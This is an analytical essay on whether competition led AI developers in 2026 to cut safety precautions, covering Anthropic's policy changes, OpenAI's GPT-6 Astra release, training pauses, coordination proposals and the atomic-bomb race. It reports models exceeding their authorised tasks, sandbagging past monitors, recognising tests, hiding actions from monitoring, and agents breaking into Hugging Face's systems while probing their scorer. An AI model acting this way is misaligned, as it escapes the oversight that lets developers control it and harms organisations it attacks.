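Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly at the level RAND calls SL4, which should stop most operations by leading state hackers. While it has competitors, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it designed for less capable attackers, so it commits to less than it thinks safety requires.

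Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained that risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

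These promises don't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, a situation that is dangerous in several of the formal models. They also don't apply when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often be the case. Better knowledge of rivals would therefore make Anthropic more likely to have to wait, which supports the case for openness in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

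The main objection to the new policy is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a developer at a disadvantage, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise for those circumstances. If every developer reasons this way, each waits for the others and nobody pauses. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

Arguably, Anthropic's old promise was never as firm as many readers thought. The 2024 version of its policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the company could always rewrite the policy. However, that exception applied once a rival had passed the threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to wait only if it has evidence about its rivals.

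Competition isn't the only possible explanation for the change. Anthropic writes that it found fixed lists of required controls too rigid for future models. Its tests were also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy records that on 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Even without rivals, a company has a reason to revise its promises when its models are approaching the point where those promises become hard to meet.

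Version 3.0 also added some precautions. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

Later revisions didn't restore the promise to pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix that ties delays to competitors.

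A smaller change from 2025 may be closer to a cut in an actual safeguard. On 14 May, Anthropic amended its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. It called the revision minor and didn't mention competition. The timing suggests Anthropic had trouble meeting the original requirement by the launch date, but doesn't explain why it kept to that date.

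### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations, although the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026)). Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop developing such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

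Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, about two weeks before the release. OpenAI described its plans for stronger monitoring and containment the same day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI therefore followed its own rules only if the measures it adopted before the release met a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did.

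OpenAI did increase several precautions. In its safety overview of Astra, it lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment test the model has to pass before employees can use it. OpenAI also found Astra much harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions, than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

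The UK AI Security Institute observed Astra going beyond its assigned task in simulations, even when the instructions made the limits explicit, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI products, reports that Astra took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 simulated cyber tasks in one configuration and 2 of 500 in a later one.

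It is harder to know how well such results predict Astra's behaviour outside tests. According to Rodriguez, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Futurum Group reports that Astra's reasoning was generally shorter and harder to monitor than Sol's. In adversarial tests, Astra could do badly on purpose without alerting monitors built to catch this. According to MindStudio, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluators probably couldn't reliably catch a model secretly doing this on its own initiative.

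MindStudio also states that Apollo had only about three days to test the model. If that is correct, the short testing times that people complained about in 2025 had continued. The claim comes from a company blog, though, and an account from Apollo or OpenAI would be better evidence.

Rodriguez claims that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. The other accounts support only the narrower claim that testers could measure how often Astra did particular things in particular simulations, but couldn't rule out that it would behave worse when it didn't think anyone was testing it. This problem applies to any model that can recognise tests, so it is an argument against releasing other such models too.

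OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relied on several layers of protection, so that if one failed, the others could limit the damage. It didn't require proof that Astra would always behave well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this approach and explains that the company checks whether the combined protections are enough for a model's abilities and for what the model can access. The weak point in this argument is that monitoring is one of the layers, and Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI accepted this decline but has said it won't tolerate a further one without new ways to check a model's alignment.

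Rodriguez names competition as OpenAI's reason for releasing Astra, arguing that each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI itself didn't give that reason. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and needed ever better models to justify their valuations. Some of that pressure would exist without rivals, because even a monopolist would have to earn back what it had spent on chips. OpenAI may also have thought the protections were good enough. It had paused some training before the release and later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't release every model as soon as it can.

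### What departing staff say

Employees can see pressures that don't appear in official documents. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and called on colleagues to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly in pursuit of a technology that could threaten humanity.

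Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his stock, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His account is therefore evidence of competitive pressure and of what he expected, but it doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a precaution.

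He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, even exaggerated beliefs about rivals influence decisions at Anthropic. This is a real-world example of the danger that Emery-Xu and colleagues saw in unfounded hype.

Other researchers who left also gave few specifics. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote when he left in February 2026 that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder. He could have meant competition, money or ambition. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. His complaint was more concrete, but it was about products more than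 rivals. Leike then joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of a company's staff, because the most worried employees are more likely to leave and those who leave for better pay rarely publish their reasons. Employees who stay have reasons to keep quiet, including their stock and their relationships with colleagues, so their silence doesn't mean they disagree with those who resigned in protest.

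Some current employees share the concerns of those who left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that current AI company employees have invited him to speak about his research, and that people inside the companies keep discussing whether they should stop. These examples don't show how common such concerns are, and an anonymous survey of current staff would be much better evidence.

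Former employees may also know more than they are allowed to disclose. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. But confidentiality agreements can still cover the details of unreleased models and tests, and former employees would need those details to show that a company had skipped a precaution.

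### Whether precautions fell overall

We can't infer an industry-wide trend from these four cases, because they were chosen for seeming to show reduced precautions. By some measures, precautions have grown. Since Anthropic published its first scaling policy, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them when writing laws.

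Ratings of companies also improved for a time. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades developers on matters such as risk assessment, transparency and planning for extreme dangers. The three leading companies received these overall grades:

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | D+ | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | D+ | C |

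In the December 2025 edition, no company scored higher than a D for planning how to control AI at least as capable as people. The institute changed its criteria between editions, so small differences mean little. It also campaigns against superintelligence. Its panel has to rely mostly on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more about the same practices. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and the release of Astra.

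Safety margins could have shrunk even if precautions improved. A bridge strengthened to hold 45 tonnes instead of 30 is closer to collapse if the traffic on it grows from 10 tonnes to 40. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Less than a year and a half later, it released a model at the Critical level, with more protections than before but also a far greater need for them.

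AI companies may not apply the protections that customers see to their own internal use of models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned in September 2026 that developers often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other organisations' computers, including at Hugging Face.

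Developers have a technical reason to switch off some safeguards during tests. Testers can't see how dangerous a model could be if it refuses dangerous requests, so OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses. That reason doesn't explain why Anthropic's models also ran without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions, since monitoring needn't stop testers from seeing what a model can do. Haste could explain the omission, as could misplaced confidence that the models couldn't get out of the test environment.

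### How far competition explains the cases

The case with the clearest evidence of a competitive motive has little evidence of reduced safeguards. Anthropic openly cited its competitors, but it withdrew a promise rather than a protection already in use. OpenAI apparently did reduce a safeguard by shortening its testing, but the people who described this were anonymous, and the company gave a different explanation.

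A company's stated motive isn't conclusive evidence of its actual motive either. Anthropic wants regulation that binds all frontier developers, and such regulation is easier to justify if no company can safely slow down alone. Blaming competitors can also be less embarrassing than admitting that a promise was too expensive or badly designed. But a company can respond to rivals without admitting it, so OpenAI's silence about competition doesn't show that rivals had no effect.

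The order of events fits the theory. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when it was well ahead of its rivals, and reportedly allowed only days for testing once they had caught up. But in those two years it also automated tests, released models more often and became a much larger business. Any of these changes could have shortened testing even without rivals.

None of the four cases shows what the developer would have done without competition. Comparing testing times just before and after a rival's unexpected launch could provide better evidence. If developers repeatedly shortened tests already under way when a competitor surprised them, but not at other times, automation and routine commercial pressure would be much less likely explanations. Outsiders can't make this comparison yet because developers don't consistently publish when they started and finished testing each model, or how long outside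 testers had access.

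## Cases in which developers slowed down and what rivals did

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work more than once while their rivals carried on with theirs. These pauses show that a company can slow down despite competition, but they don't show how much the companies lost by pausing or whether rivals slowed down too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 led to several of the pauses. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored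 their test worked.

The attack did little damage, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was serious because a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. This is one well-informed person's forecast. He also wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the accident had been its own. Anthropic had already had similar but less severe accidents.

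### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

After the attack, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of the training for Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and raise its alignment standards. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

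When OpenAI described these changes on 18 August, it cited both the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had disclosed that evidence on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a day after concluding that it couldn't rule out that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

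Anthropic paused work in the same period. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It then stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also stopped training these models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 1 September.

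OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between computers and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

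It later said this pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but this claim is hard to check without a figure.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Two days later, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and at first let only some customers use it, according to 9to5Google and Business Today. OpenAI had similarly limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers that included the US government. Restricting a finished model can prevent misuse, but it doesn't necessarily slow the developer, whose own researchers can still use the model to build the next one.

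Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, the longest delay of the year, for reasons that had little to do with Hugging Face. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April and kept first place on Epoch AI's index until mid-June. This is the clearest example of a developer losing ground by holding back a model, although only Anthropic could say how large its lead had been.

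These pauses are consistent with the careful-or-fast game, in which a developer slows down if hurrying would hurt it enough. A company whose agents break into other companies' computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and investigations, so it bears much of the harm itself. The harder test is whether a developer will slow down before anything has gone wrong, to avoid harm that would fall mostly on other people.

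### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 comes closer to that test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to get through its most dangerous stretch safely. Anthropic had therefore decided not to begin pretraining its next model in November, as planned, but to wait at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work wasn't good enough by January.

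Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company postponed the full internal use of one advanced model to do more testing and strengthen its monitoring.

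*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model stays on top of Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could lose first place through a delay like this, but it is much shorter than the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. Six weeks of progress adds about 1.7 points on the index, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so outsiders couldn't detect the delay in Anthropic's test results. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because it continued research on a smaller scale.

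Anthropic's six-week delay is also much shorter than the time Amodei thinks safety research needs. In his September essay, he argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers can now study these problems in real systems, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

A more basic objection, from Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was now using its chips for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

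There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement could get it sued, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus said the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft. That part of the delay would make sense even for a developer that cared only about winning, because stolen weights would give a rival the developer's most valuable know-how.

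Anthropic meanwhile kept selling new products. It released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

Anthropic also began testing a rule that limits how fast AI can improve itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though researchers can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

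The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly each model can help build the next. Suppose a developer makes no progress on a new model until the wait is over. The time from one model to the next would then be:

| Time needed to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| **90 days** | 104 days | 180 days |
| **30 days** | 44 days | 120 days |
| **10 days** | 24 days | 100 days |

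At today's pace, a 14-day wait adds little to the time between models. If AI could build its successor in ten days, the same wait would more than double that time, and a 90-day wait would make it ten times as long. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction under control. The wait would slow a developer less than the table suggests, because the developer could use its previous model in the meantime. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

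### Whether the restraint spread

Rivals kept releasing models. In the two weeks after OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, the Hindustan Times reported. Musk's company released Grok 4.6, according to 9to5Mac, and Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as it was describing its own pauses, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. The Chinese company Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models at about the same time, according to SiliconANGLE.

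Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, during Anthropic's delay, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, which reposts commentary. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the danger Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down.

These releases are poor evidence that the rivals ignored the pauses. Developers finish most of the work on a model long before its release, so a September launch reflects decisions made in the spring or earlier. OpenAI hadn't announced its September pause when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that release couldn't have been a response to the pause. If a rival did slow down in response, this would show up months later as a gap between releases, or in training records, which developers don't publish.

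OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time, but each had its own reason to stop, because both had just found their agents breaking into other people's computers. The timing therefore doesn't show that restraint spread from one to the other. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August, so it probably began before OpenAI announced its own on 18 August. To test whether restraint spreads, we would need a developer that paused after a rival did, without having had an accident itself.

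Matching a rival's pause is also difficult when news arrives late. OpenAI had disclosed its pause by 25 September, the Associated Press reported. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that stopped on 25 September and waited for the announcement before restarting would have lost four weeks of training to match an 11-day pause. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this problem of delay.

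Developers matched each other's promises more readily. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged to do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. A few days later, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

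On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. NDTV Profit's account of the statement mentions no new delay to match Anthropic's. The evidence so far shows developers copying each other's promises about safety practices, but not each other's delays.

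Amodei says good practices spread through a "race to the top". He asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and says those companies become more interested in a practice after a few people have mentioned it. This could work for monitoring or outside evaluation, which attract staff without taking up much of a company's time. It is less likely to work for a delay, because a rival can gain by not copying it. Amodei admits that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the competition. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that by leading, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that even its own practices are far from adequate.

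### What the joint efforts commit anyone to

Developers and governments also tried to act together in 2026. Most of their efforts don't limit speed:

| Effort | Who has committed to it | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ***Pacing the Frontier* letter** | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Speed, in principle |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Safety practices |
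| **White House Accord** | Six technology companies, voluntarily | Safety practices |
| **US–China incident channel and dialogue** | The two governments | Shared knowledge of incidents |
| **Publishing a measure of capability** | OpenAI, by its own promise | Rivals' knowledge of its progress |
| **Amodei's proposed law** | Nobody yet | Speed and safety practices |

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter within hours of its publication, according to Fortune (2026). Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's training pauses, including the commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher. But he added that next time companies should act before agents get out of control. The accidents are enough to explain those pauses, and an endorsement doesn't oblige a company to stop anything.

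**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders, such as METR's staff, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The evaluators can't slow a company down themselves, but they could confirm that a delay was real, which critics of Anthropic's announcement say nobody can do.

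The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. This secrecy makes it harder to check whether rivals are being careful.

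The White House Accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It also sets no limit on the speed of development, so a company could comply fully while racing. A few days earlier, President Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

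The United States and China agreed at Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, Axios reported. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI. Amodei welcomed the channel. In his September essay, he also wanted the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. China could see this combination as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

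OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued, as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, that cautious developers would be at a competitive disadvantage without common standards. It also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

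To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexities. OpenAI promised to publish its models' perplexity over time, although the figure is commercially sensitive. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes comparisons difficult.

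If others did the same, rivals could see who was speeding up, but also whether they were nearly level. Publication could therefore calm the race or intensify it, as in the formal models of openness.

**Amodei's proposed law** is the only one of these efforts that would limit how fast companies develop AI. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also either cap the computing power a company devotes to making models more capable or forbid the company to train or deploy models above a certain capability level without adequate safety measures. Amodei prefers the second method, with an agency setting the levels. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

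An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The biggest difference between his plan and OpenAI's is enforcement. UA.News notes that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Companies may also need a law to cooperate at all. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The most likely obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production. A pact to develop models more slowly could count as one of these agreements. A company that delays its own training, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, avoids this problem. A legal limit also avoids it, because each company then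 obeys the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

### The charge that regulation protects incumbents

Many critics think leading companies ask for regulation because it would hurt their competitors more than themselves. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, made a similar charge against Amodei's second essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that regulation would let companies that can afford large legal teams write the rules and then keep others out. He also pointed out that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

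In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares the suspicion but wants more regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. He doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

The critics got new evidence in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. A single federal law that overrode stricter state laws would be convenient for a large company.

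Amodei's November proposal is harder to explain as self-protection. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says companies should remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A company looking for protection would usually want the opposite. The economist Alex Tabarrok has another reply, according to UA.News. He argues that regulatory capture normally happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people in it are wary of the industry.

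Requiring audits and evaluators at every AI company could keep newcomers out, because they cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic. Amodei would require them only at companies at or near the frontier. A speed limit at the frontier would do more to help followers, who could keep advancing at full speed until they reached the frontier.

Still, the leading developers could gain from a rule that slowed all of them down. Anthropic, for example, depends on sales of its newest models to pay for its enormous computing commitments. If every leading developer had to release new models less often, each could earn money from its current ones for longer without worrying that a rival would replace them. The same rule would give safety researchers more time, but we can't tell from the companies' interest in it whether the public would benefit too.

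## Comparison with earlier technology races

Most of the pauses and promises of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know what they achieved, but the outcomes of earlier technology races are known. Four are well documented: the atomic bomb, the missile gap between the United States and the Soviet Union, the mapping of protein structures, and the Boeing 737 MAX. They aren't a random sample, because investigators and historians know most about races that became famous, often after something went wrong.

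### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that uranium atoms could split, and published it within weeks. Physicists in several countries realised that a bomb might be possible. Those who had fled Germany feared that Hitler would get one first and use it to win the war.

Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb during the Second World War, although nuclear fission was discovered there and it started with some of the world's best physicists. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to research on a reactor. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Money and industrial capacity mattered more in this race than an early lead in know-how.

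The Allies didn't know how far behind Germany was in developing an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty partly explains why the United States favoured development over safety. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb. He later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

In November 1944, Allied agents found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left at the end of that year, after hearing that Germany had given up. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

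In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, a 1985 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rotblat described why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A race can continue after the original rival is no longer competing if the people running it find other reasons to go on.

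In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen in the air. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until it burned the whole atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay development so that physicists could do more calculations and tests.

Such a reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the losses would always be larger. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report. They put the ratio of losses to gains at at least about 1.6, and found that it fell that low only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach.

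The physicists therefore took the worst danger seriously during a race, although they needed little time to check it. Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test, in July 1945, and the report a year later called for further work on the question.

Calculations like this can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That test and the 1945 test in New Mexico, which nearby residents had not been warned about, both harmed people who had no say in the race.

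Secrecy sometimes worked in the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would be useful in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got poor results and relied on scarce heavy water instead. But the lack of publications could also give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on splitting uranium, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

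Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that revealed which methods had worked. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, ending a US monopoly of about four years. Two months earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The United States thus underestimated the Soviet program, after earlier overestimating the German one.

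The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The country had capable physicists of its own, and a shortage of uranium held them back. Stolen information shortened the American lead, but the Soviet Union still needed uranium, much as an AI developer that is behind still needs chips.

The monopoly was also less useful than people had expected. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. American leaders weren't willing to use it for every purpose, so being first didn't let them dictate terms.

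### The missile gap

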